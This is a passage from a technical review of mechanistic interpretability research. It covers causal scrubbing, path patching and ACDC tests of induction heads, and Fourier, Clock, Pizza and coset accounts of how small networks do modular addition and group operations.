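That explanation is not very specific, though, because the untouched heads could be passing on any information. A more specific version replaced the output of heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 in the queries with what they would write if they attended only to the current token, and resampled the difference between that and their actual output. This version scored 86%, and most of the loss came from the keys, because head 0.0 does not always attend to the previous token. After an apostrophe that takes up two tokens, for instance, it sometimes attends to the word before the apostrophe. Sorting positions into typical and atypical, and swapping attention patterns only within each group, raised the score to 89%.

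| Explanation of the induction heads' inputs | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| With layer-0 re-encoding of tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| With the last three tokens as well | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| With four layer-0 heads left untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| With the same-token heads idealised instead | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
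| With exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Resampling confirmed that the two induction heads matter, and every version included the previous-token head. The outline of the mechanism also held up. But the induction heads turned out to get their information from more than two sources, as the corrected diagram by Elhage and colleagues had already suggested.

How badly the simple account failed is less clear. Buck Shlegeris, a Redwood researcher, later commented that the results proved induction heads were not the simple circuit many people had claimed, and that such findings led the group to give up interpretability research a few months afterwards. But in another comment, the team admitted being confused about what the percentages mean. An account that scores 35% could be basically wrong, or mostly right but missing several small factors. For induction, the refinements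 favour the second reading, because most of them added inputs to the textbook account without removing any of its steps.

*How do induction heads actually work in transformers* also gives a reason to expect real induction heads to differ from the ideal mechanism. A head with limited capacity would need surprisingly efficient compression to match any token with itself and then copy any other token. The paper's quick experiments on a two-layer transformer also suggested that the ideal mechanism is incomplete, but neither of the two more detailed accounts it proposed explained the behaviour well.

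Later work on larger models found some of the same complications. Saanum (2025) reported that some induction heads in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B take account of the tokens before the matched one, much as in the three-token refinement. A 2026 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online research journal, examined a head that matches loosely related words in poetry. The head was loose only in where it attended, and its copying was as simple as a literal induction head's. In Redwood's small model, too, the values were easy to explain but the queries and keys were not. These are individual cases, however. *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns that many people wrongly believe researchers have worked out the mechanism in larger models, when the evidence there is mostly that certain heads behave like induction heads.

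### Path patching: a stricter metric and every token

Redwood's score compared average losses, so improvements at some tokens could cancel out damage at others. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) retested the same heads in the same model using a metric that prevents this cancellation.

Path patching divides a network into all the routes from its input to its output. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, whose outputs are added to a residual stream:

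G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route. Giving each appearance its own label produces

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test whether f₁ needs the output of f₀, a researcher replaces the input x₃ with another text and keeps the other inputs unchanged. Wang and colleagues had used a simpler form of this technique, called path patching, on the indirect object identification task. The general version handles any set of paths and feeds the same replacement text to every path outside the hypothesis. It is a special case of causal scrubbing that omits the finer swaps and needs only two texts per run.

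For induction, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues averaged the absolute change in loss at each token. If the loss rises by 1 at one token and falls by 1 at another, the earlier metric gives 0 and this one gives 1. They scaled the result against the change from resampling every path through the two induction heads, so 0% again means that an explanation is no better than assuming the heads play no role. They also scored all of the first 300 tokens in each of 100,000 web texts, not just those where induction tends to help.

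The textbook account did worse on this test. It explained 64% for the values alone, 49% for the queries alone, 53% for the keys alone, and 28% for all three together. The test of the keys was more lenient than before, because head 0.0 could now pass on the current token or any earlier one. The lower scores therefore reflect the harder metric and the wider choice of tokens. The joint score also no longer matched the product of the separate scores, which is only about 17%.

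The same repairs still helped. Adding the layer-0 re-encoding of tokens raised the joint score to 49%, and a three-token window raised it to 55%. This shows that the main revisions did not depend on averaging losses or on selecting favourable tokens, but it isn't an independent replication, because the model and some of the researchers were the same.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at which words the patched model predicted worse to find what their explanation was still missing. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, these included "Bat" and "Newport" when they had appeared earlier. The researchers proposed that head 1.5 both performs induction and "parrots", meaning that it raises the probability of words that have already occurred, especially names, whether or not the current token matches anything. Tests on narrower sets of tokens fitted this idea. The existing explanation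 left about a quarter of the effect unaccounted for where induction was useful, but more than half on uncommon repeated words. Adding the paths needed for parroting raised the overall score to 73.5%.

Ablating head 1.5 removes both induction and the head's other job, so the resulting damage measures the importance of the whole head and overstates the importance of induction.

Path patching can also miss components, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate with a vote. If several identical components decide an output by majority, any majority of them explains the output perfectly, and the score does not show that the others exist.

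They also showed that the replacement text determines which components look important. GPT-2 small continues "The organization estimates that [N]-" with another number about 88% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, but giving that head a different number left it at 88%. The head seems to help the model recognise that some number is present, without affecting which number comes next, so adding noise reveals its role but swapping one number for another does not.

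### ACDC: letting an algorithm find the heads

In both Redwood studies, people chose the heads and proposed the explanation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC is still a standard example of automated discovery, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to explain the approach.

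ACDC starts with the full graph of the model and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tries removing the incoming edges one at a time, replacing what passes along the edge with its value on a corrupted input. Let G be the full model and H the part that remains. The algorithm permanently deletes an edge if

KL(G, H without the edge) − KL(G, H) < τ

where KL is the divergence between the two sets of predictions and τ is a threshold the researcher picks. A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit. In effect, ACDC runs a simple causal scrubbing test at every step, in which each edge either matters or doesn't.

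Conmy and colleagues ran the search on the same two-layer model, whose graph has 305 edges. They used 40 passages of 300 tokens containing a repeated pair A B … A B, and scored only the prediction of the second B. They ran it once replacing activations with resampled ones and once replacing them with zeros. At the same threshold, both runs found induction heads 1.5 and 1.6 and previous-token head 0.0, which Redwood's researchers had already identified by eye.

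This is the most direct evidence from these studies that the component list does not depend on the ablation method, since the model, the task and the search procedure stayed the same. Changing the scoring metric also made little difference to the trade-off between circuit size and performance. Conmy and colleagues searched with KL divergence and then scored the circuits by loss, which is a weaker check than repeating the search with a different metric.

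The same switch to zeros gave much worse results on another task, completing the list of arguments in a Python function's documentation. With resampling, ACDC found a circuit of 98 edges with a KL divergence of 0.67 from the full model. With zeros and the same threshold, the circuit had 177 edges and a divergence of 3.35. For induction, zeros generally gave somewhat better circuits than resampling, which puzzled the researchers. They suggested that zeros might more effectively disable components that work against the right answer.

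When either of two inputs is enough to produce an output, ACDC deletes the first one it tries and then keeps the other. The two induction heads do similar work, but ACDC kept both, which suggests that neither could fully replace the other at that threshold. The order in which ACDC tried the heads still affected the quality of the induction circuits, which is a reason to trust the list of heads more than the exact set of edges.

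As a control, Conmy and colleagues scrambled the model's weights and searched for circuits that reproduced the original model's predictions. All the methods did much better on the trained model, as they should if they are detecting a real mechanism. But two rival search methods also improved their scores on the scrambled network when they replaced activations with zeros, which suggests that they can find circuits that don't exist.

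None of these studies tried mean ablation on the induction heads. For this model, the comparison covers only zero and resample ablation.

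## 2023: the Fourier algorithm for modular addition and the ablations that tested it

The lack of a mean ablation matters less for modular addition than for induction heads, because zero and mean ablation are the same operation on the parts of the network that carry the answer. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, which means taking the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 70 + 50 gives 7. Their work extended an analysis by Nanda and Lieberum (2022), *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*.

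The input has three tokens, a, b and "=", and the model gives its answer at the "=". It has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP block of 512 neurons. Only 113 × 113 = 12,769 inputs are possible, and Nanda and colleagues trained the model on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The model memorised the training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data but kept failing on the test pairs until roughly pass 10,000, when test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

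### Adding by rotation

On a clock face with 113 hours, each number corresponds to an angle. Turning by a and then by b ends at a + b, and the wrap-around takes care of itself. The network stores angles as sines and cosines. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113, so that adding 1 to a number turns it by k/113 of a full circle. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
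2. The attention heads and the MLP block multiply these together to get the waves of the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise. The last step is only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the weights can store. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the scores to get the logits. Nanda and colleagues call the method Fourier multiplication, after the Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves.

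The arithmetic is easy to follow with 5 in place of 113. Take a = 3, b = 4 and k = 1, so each step is 72 degrees. The angle for 3 is 216 degrees, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59. The angle for 4 is 288 degrees, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. The formulas in step 2 then give

cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81

sin(w(a+b)) = (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59

These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, which is the angle for 2. Step 3 compares that angle with each candidate's:

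| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

### Why one frequency is not enough

Here the right answer scores 0.69 higher than its nearest competitors. With 113 numbers and k = 1, its neighbours score cos(2π/113) = 0.998, and the margin shrinks to 0.0015. Using a different frequency on its own doesn't widen the margin. Because 113 is prime, changing k only reassigns the same 113 scores to different candidates. At k = 14, for example, the closest competitors are the candidates 8 away from the right answer, since 14 × 8 = 112, which is one step short of a full circle of 113.

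Adding frequencies helps because each one gives high scores to different wrong answers. A candidate 8 away from the right answer scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.99 at k = 35. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59, a margin of 2.41.

### Finding the waves in the network

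Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and waves at frequencies 1 to 56. Weights with no special relation to waves would spread over all 56. The embedding had sizeable components at only six, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of those, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. The attention weights, the neurons' activations and the logits all rose and fell periodically as a and b changed.

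The output weights matched step 3 closely. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the matrix that turns neuron activations into logits from ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, with an error under 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along each direction, a single wave of a + b explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' combined activity. A weighted sum of the five cos(w(a+b−c)) terms explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

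Multiplication is the hard part for a network built mostly from weighted sums. Attention offers one way to do it, since a head multiplies what it copies by how much it attends. At the "=", each head divides almost all of its attention between a and b, and the share that goes to a is close to

0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

where α and β are constants and each head has one frequency. This formula explains 98% to 99% of the variance in each head's attention. The weight on a therefore contains cos(wb), the content copied from a contains cos(wa), and the head's output contains their product. Two of the heads work this way. The other two copy nearly identical content with attention weights that add up to 1, so the variation cancels out, and they only make the waves larger.

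The MLP block also multiplies. Its neurons replace negative inputs with zero, which turns a sum of waves into a mixture that includes their products. The reasons for this step are less clear than those for the rest of the account. *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024) repeated the analysis from teaching materials that offered only a rough argument for it. But the products explain more of the neurons' activity after negative inputs are set to zero than before, as the argument predicts.

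For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with sines, cosines and their products at one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Balcells found that the other 79 fire on almost every input, so the ReLU hardly affects them. Leaving them out still raised the loss from 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, so they do something useful.

### Removing the frequencies

A wave can fit an activation well even if the network does not use it. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss again. For comparison, giving all 113 answers equal probability produces a loss of ln 113, about 4.73.

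| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves of a + b in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten output directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten output directions | 5.27 |

Keeping only the key frequencies does no harm, and removing them leaves the network worse than guessing. Nanda and colleagues also removed each of the 56 frequencies from the logits separately. Removing any of the five key ones raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. As with induction heads, the researchers had identified the important parts without using ablation, in this case from the size of the waves in the weights, so the ablation tests could have failed.

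The loss improves even though most of the signal is gone. The discarded components appear to be mostly leftovers from memorisation, which add noise on pairs the network has not seen. The intact network already answers essentially every test pair correctly, so the improvement comes from giving the correct answers higher probability.

How necessary a single frequency looks depends on the metric. Balcells used saved weights with the same five key frequencies and removed the contribution of one frequency's neurons at a time. The loss rose from 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ to between 0.0002 (frequency 14) and 0.024 (frequency 52), an increase of roughly 1,000 to 120,000 times. Accuracy would hardly change. When the network answers wrongly, it gives the right answer a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least 0.69, so an average loss of 0.024 allows at most 3.5% wrong answers. The loss therefore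 shows that every key frequency matters, while accuracy would show that the network needs them only if several were removed together.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) adds a control that the 2023 work lacked. It studies small networks that add modulo 31, ranks each network's frequencies by the size of the waves in its first-layer weights, and keeps or removes the top ones. For the control, it keeps or removes the same number of randomly chosen frequencies and averages the results over 20 draws. Both the standard network and one trained with a different learning rule depended on their top-ranked frequencies, though the second spread that dependence over more of them. The metric was test accuracy, which suits this design better because the design removes frequencies in groups.

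### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues also applied these ablations to copies of the network saved during training, using the key frequencies of the finished network. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only a constant and the terms for the waves of a + b at the key frequencies in the logits, and it measures how well the network would do with the Fourier algorithm alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do without the algorithm on pairs it may have memorised.

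| Phase | Passes | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The algorithm forms gradually over thousands of training passes before grokking, the seemingly sudden drop in test loss. That drop occurs only when the network loses what it had memorised. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training and so favours the solution that needs smaller ones.

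Removing the same frequencies from the copy of the network at pass 1,000 does little damage, so the later damage comes from the network's growing reliance on them, not from any general harm caused by the removal. In a run without weight decay, the network never generalised and its excluded loss never rose.

Both measures depend on the key frequencies, which are known only after training. Nanda and colleagues tried a version of excluded loss that avoids this by removing each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the largest loss. It gave broadly similar curves, but it still doesn't predict when grokking will happen.

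### Other seeds, primes and architectures

Four more networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, each used three or four key frequencies. In these networks, the waves of a + b explained 93% to 99% of the variance along the output directions. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all the others lowered it from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The networks therefore learned the same algorithm with different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) later analysed how this happens in a simpler network without attention, where the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron learns.

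Nanda and colleagues then varied the set-up, and concluded that every network trained with weight decay that learned to generalise used some version of the algorithm. For these runs they mostly report how well the waves fit, and not what happened when they removed the key frequencies:

| Set-up | Runs | Key frequencies | Share of logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 90% of pairs used in training | 6 | 2 to 5 | 64% to 99% |
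| Two layers | 5 | 3 to 5 | 84% to 92% |
| Addition modulo 53 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 89% to 98% |
| Addition modulo 109 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 95% to 98% |
| Dropout instead of weight decay | 6 | 5 to 9 | 71% to 89% |

The 64% comes from a network trained on 80% of the pairs. It used only two key frequencies, 38 and 41, and still got more than 99.95% of test pairs right. The paper does not explain the remaining 36% of its variance. The other five networks in that row all reached at least 91%.

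The embeddings of the dropout networks were not concentrated on a few frequencies, so they lacked the first sign of the algorithm, but the waves still explained most of the networks' logits. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these networks had not trained for long enough, or that they needed redundancy because dropout could switch off any neuron.

All these networks were transformers of similar design. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that later studies found different circuits when they changed the training settings.

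### Why zero and mean ablation coincide

Every wave in the algorithm averages zero over the inputs, so mean ablation and zero ablation replace it with the same value and produce identical models.

To see why, fix b and let a run from 0 to p − 1, where p is the modulus. The remainder of a + b then takes each value from 0 to p − 1 exactly once. The average of cos(w(a+b)) over all pairs is therefore the average of cos(2πks/p) over all values s. With ω = exp(2πi/p), the cosines and sines are the real and imaginary parts of a geometric series:

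1 + ωᵏ + ω²ᵏ + … + ω⁽ᵖ⁻¹⁾ᵏ = (ωᵖᵏ − 1) / (ωᵏ − 1) = 0

The numerator is zero because ωᵖ = 1, and the denominator is zero only when k is a multiple of p. In the example with p = 5, the scores therefore add up to zero: 1 + 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.81 − 0.81 = 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses the same sum to show that waves of different frequencies are independent of each other, so removing one leaves the others unchanged.

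Zero and mean ablation agree for more than the five key frequencies. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) points out that every function that depends only on a + b and averages to zero is a combination of the non-constant waves of a + b. Anything a network represents about the answer, apart from a constant, is therefore such a combination, so the two ablations of it agree.

The small input set removes another choice in mean ablation. Miller and colleagues note that researchers must decide how many inputs to average over, as well as which ones. Li and Janson used 20,000 samples to estimate the means in their language tasks. Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible input pairs, so a researcher can average over all of them and doesn't need to pick a reference distribution.

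A researcher could still average over a smaller set of pairs. Using a random 30% of them would change little, since a wave's average would typically be about 1% of its height. But if the pairs all had the same sum, the waves would be constant on that set, and mean ablation would remove nothing.

### Where the argument stops

The argument applies to waves, not to whole components. A ReLU neuron's average output is positive unless the neuron is always off. If its input is a cosine with amplitude 1, its output averages about 0.32. Zero ablation removes that average and mean ablation keeps it, so the two can give different results for a neuron, a head or the MLP block, even in this network.

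Zero ablation and mean or resample ablation give very different results for one path in this trained network, as they did for head B in the earlier toy example. The residual stream carries the original vector at the "=" past the attention heads to the MLP block. When Nanda and colleagues set this path to zero, the loss rose to 19.1. But the token there is always "=", so the vector is the same for every input. Mean or resample ablation would replace it with an identical vector and leave the loss at 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

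Nanda and colleagues also zero-ablated the attention heads, which raised the loss to 24.3. They report no mean ablation of the heads, so it is unclear how much of that increase comes from removing a constant. They ran both methods on the path that carries the residual stream past the MLP block. Zero ablation raised the loss to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ and mean ablation raised it to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷. Accuracy did not change with either method, and they treated the path as unimportant.

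Constants also matter when a researcher keeps only the key frequencies, because this removes the average logit of each answer unless it is deliberately kept. Restricted loss retains this constant term. The test that kept only the key frequencies in the logits apparently dropped it, because the 40 terms it retained match the number of non-constant terms at five frequencies, but the loss still stayed tiny.

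Resample ablation differs even for the waves, because it puts in another pair's waves instead of removing them. In the example with p = 5, suppose that training has multiplied all the scores by 10, and draw the replacement from all 25 pairs:

| Metric | Intact | Zero or mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average logit of the right answer | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Loss | 0.002 | 1.6 | 10 |

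After zero or mean ablation, the network gives every answer the same probability. After resampling, it assigns high probability to the other pair's answer, which is correct one time in five. The average logit and the accuracy are the same in both cases, but the loss is about six times as high after resampling.

Redwood objects that zero and mean ablation take a model too far from activations it could really produce, a point Conmy and colleagues also cite. The objection has some force here, because the cosine and sine of an angle always lie on a circle, and setting both to zero moves the network to the centre, where no input puts it. But most of the tests that removed frequencies acted on the logits or on the last step before them, which is a weighted sum. In those tests, no later component could respond badly to the unusual value or compensate for the missing one, so self-repair could not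 hide the damage.

Nanda and colleagues report no resample ablation of either the waves or the components. If the account is right, replacing all the key waves with those from another input pair should make the network give that pair's answer. This would be a stricter test than removing the waves.

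## 2023 to 2026: whether other networks add in the same way

Ablating a network shows how that network adds, but a slightly different one may add in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like the networks of Nanda and colleagues. In the other, every head gave all positions the same fixed weight, so attention could not multiply anything. Both learned to add perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but only the first used the Fourier algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. They call the second network's method the Pizza.

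### Adding by taking a midpoint

The Clock adds two angles. The Pizza instead finds the midpoint between two points on the circle:

½ (cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The last bracket is a direction that depends only on a + b, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The network has to compute which line the midpoint is on, much like finding the right slice of a pizza.

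The direction's angle is half the angle of the sum, and the midpoint can fall on either side of the centre. Doubling the angle gives the angle of the sum. It also makes the side irrelevant, because opposite directions differ by half a circle, which doubles to a full circle. An MLP block can double the angle approximately using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, so two neurons can compute an absolute value as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

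At each frequency, the two algorithms give candidate c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is the same for every candidate, so the right answer still scores highest, but by a smaller margin. In the earlier example with p = 5 and k = 1, three pairs of numbers add up to 2:

| Pair | Midpoint's distance from centre | Clock margin | Pizza margin |
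|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 + 4 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 0 + 2 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

If the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, the margin nearly disappears, so a Pizza network needs other frequencies to handle those pairs.

Some of the ablations that supported the Clock would give the same results on a Pizza network. Both algorithms write their scores to the logits through cos(wc) and sin(wc), so removing those output directions destroys the answer in both. Zero and mean ablation also agree for both, because the Pizza's waves average zero too. When p is odd, the pairs with a given difference a − b include every sum exactly once. A researcher could find the key frequencies in a Pizza network, confirm them with both ablation methods and still be wrong about how the network adds.

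### Measurements that separate them

Zhong and colleagues first compared how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect. The Clock multiplies them, so the effects generally differ. The similarity between the two effects, where 1 means they have the same direction, averaged 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in the ordinary one.

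The second measurement, distance irrelevance, uses the logit of the correct answer:

distance irrelevance = (average spread among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs)

In a pure Pizza, this logit depends only on a − b, so the value is 0. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

A different kind of ablation also separated the Pizza and Clock networks. Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle in the embeddings and removed everything else. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every answer wrong at certain differences between a and b. The Clock network also made mistakes, but they did not depend on the difference. The researchers found this contrast by checking which inputs failed, and an average loss would have hidden it. With three circles, the Pizza network reached 91.4% accuracy and the Clock network 100%.

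How well a formula fits the logits is weaker evidence. *Grokking Can Be Steered* tested this on artificial logits that followed either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm exactly. Each algorithm's waves explained 81% of the variance in the other's logits. Several of Nanda and colleagues' network variants had fits of around 80%, so those fits alone don't establish that the networks were Clocks.

### Moving from one algorithm to the other

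To find out what decides between the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention:

attention used = α · (learned attention) + (1 − α) · (constant attention)

"The Clock and the Pizza" reports results from many one-layer transformers trained with different values of α, the attention rate. As the rate increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock. Wider networks needed a higher rate to switch. The paper suggests that extra width helps the linear layers more than attention, because each attention weight remains a single number. Networks near the boundary may use the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others.

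Many networks seemed to fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that counted as circular, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. The other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* later offered an explanation. Researchers usually plot the embeddings along their two main directions, which gives a circle only if both directions carry waves of the same frequency. In the non-circular plots it examined, the features were still periodic, but the two directions had different frequencies.

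### How the neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the Pizza's MLP block doubles the angle by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the weights do it. Each neuron shifts the incoming wave by its own angle φ, and its output weights shift by almost exactly 2φ. Adding up the neurons then approximates an integral, just as adding up thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve:

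∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π

In the network they studied most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also proved limits on this error from the weights alone, without running every input. These limits, between 48% and 70%, are informative but much looser than the measured error.

One result was puzzling. The network had constant attention, yet the Clock formula fitted its logits better than the Pizza formula did (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

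−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

This term helps the right answer most when a and b are opposite each other, which is where the Pizza is weakest. The network's output therefore resembles a Clock's, even though a Pizza computes most of it.

Networks can also avoid the weak pairs without attention. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network in which each neuron shifts the wave of a by one random angle and the wave of b by another, and its output weights shift by the sum of the two. It proves that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Because the two shifts are independent, averaging over many neurons removes a − b from the score, which produces a Clock-like score without attention heads. High distance irrelevance is therefore more reliable evidence about the logits than about how the network computed them. The same applies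 to the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, whose distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 for every random seed and learning rule.

### Two explanations of networks that combine permutations

A similar dispute arose over a broader family of tasks. Modular addition is an example of a group, a set whose elements combine according to certain rules. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, in which combining two rearrangements means doing one and then the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks use one algorithm for all finite groups.

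Their algorithm uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. For the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

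In a network trained on permutations of five objects, two representations accounted for nearly everything in the embeddings. Removing ρ(ab) for the larger one from the neurons raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 that comes from guessing. Keeping only the parts of the logits that the algorithm predicted reduced the loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues found similar features in networks trained on seven groups, although the choice of representations varied between random seeds. The ablations were less clean in transformers that added modulo 118, where keeping only the predicted parts raised the average loss from 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.26.

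Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is +1 or −1. They concluded that the neurons detect cosets, which here are sets of permutations that share a property, such as moving object 1 to place 5.

Suppose a neuron checks whether object 1 ends up in place 5 after two permutations. The first permutation sends object 1 to some intermediate place, and the second moves whatever is in some particular place to place 5. Object 1 ends up in place 5 only if those two places are the same. The neuron can test this by giving the five places the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then subtracting the second place's number from the first's, which gives zero only if the places match. If the neuron fires, object 1 is not in place 5. Twenty-five such checks, one for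 each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify the combined permutation.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects. In 126 of them, removing every neuron that did not respond to cosets left accuracy unchanged. They then altered the networks in ways that should matter, or should not, if the coset account is right:

| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
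|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the embeddings of the two permutations | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of one permutation's input | 0% | 22.4 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The last result is the most distinctive, because nothing in the matrix account predicts that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would help. A coset neuron only needs to detect whether its inputs cancel, and the absolute value detects the negative remainders that ReLU misses.

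Ablation could not settle the dispute, because largely the same weights matter under both accounts. A function that is constant on cosets contains only certain representations, so a coset neuron also looks like a representation neuron. Stander and colleagues showed that even the match between logits and traces could arise from counting the cosets that ab and c share.

### What each side had missed

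Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. A representation's matrices can simply shuffle a small set of vectors, as rotating a tetrahedron shuffles its corners. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron's weights come from a pair of vectors in such a set. These neurons use a single representation and are also constant on cosets, as the earlier accounts had observed.

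Their account also explained a puzzling result from the earlier work. Permutations of five objects have two representations with 4 × 4 matrices, and networks learn one much more often than the other. The smallest suitable set of vectors has 5 members for the more common representation and 10 for the other. A complete circuit needs at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, so it needs at least 25 neurons for the more common representation and 100 for the other.

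Wu and colleagues then repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. Passing these interventions was therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them would have counted strongly against it.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

As a stricter test, Wu and colleagues used each explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer's logit is above the others. It then calculates how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. A good explanation makes the proof quicker than checking every input, because the idealised network's symmetry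 lets one input stand for all of them.

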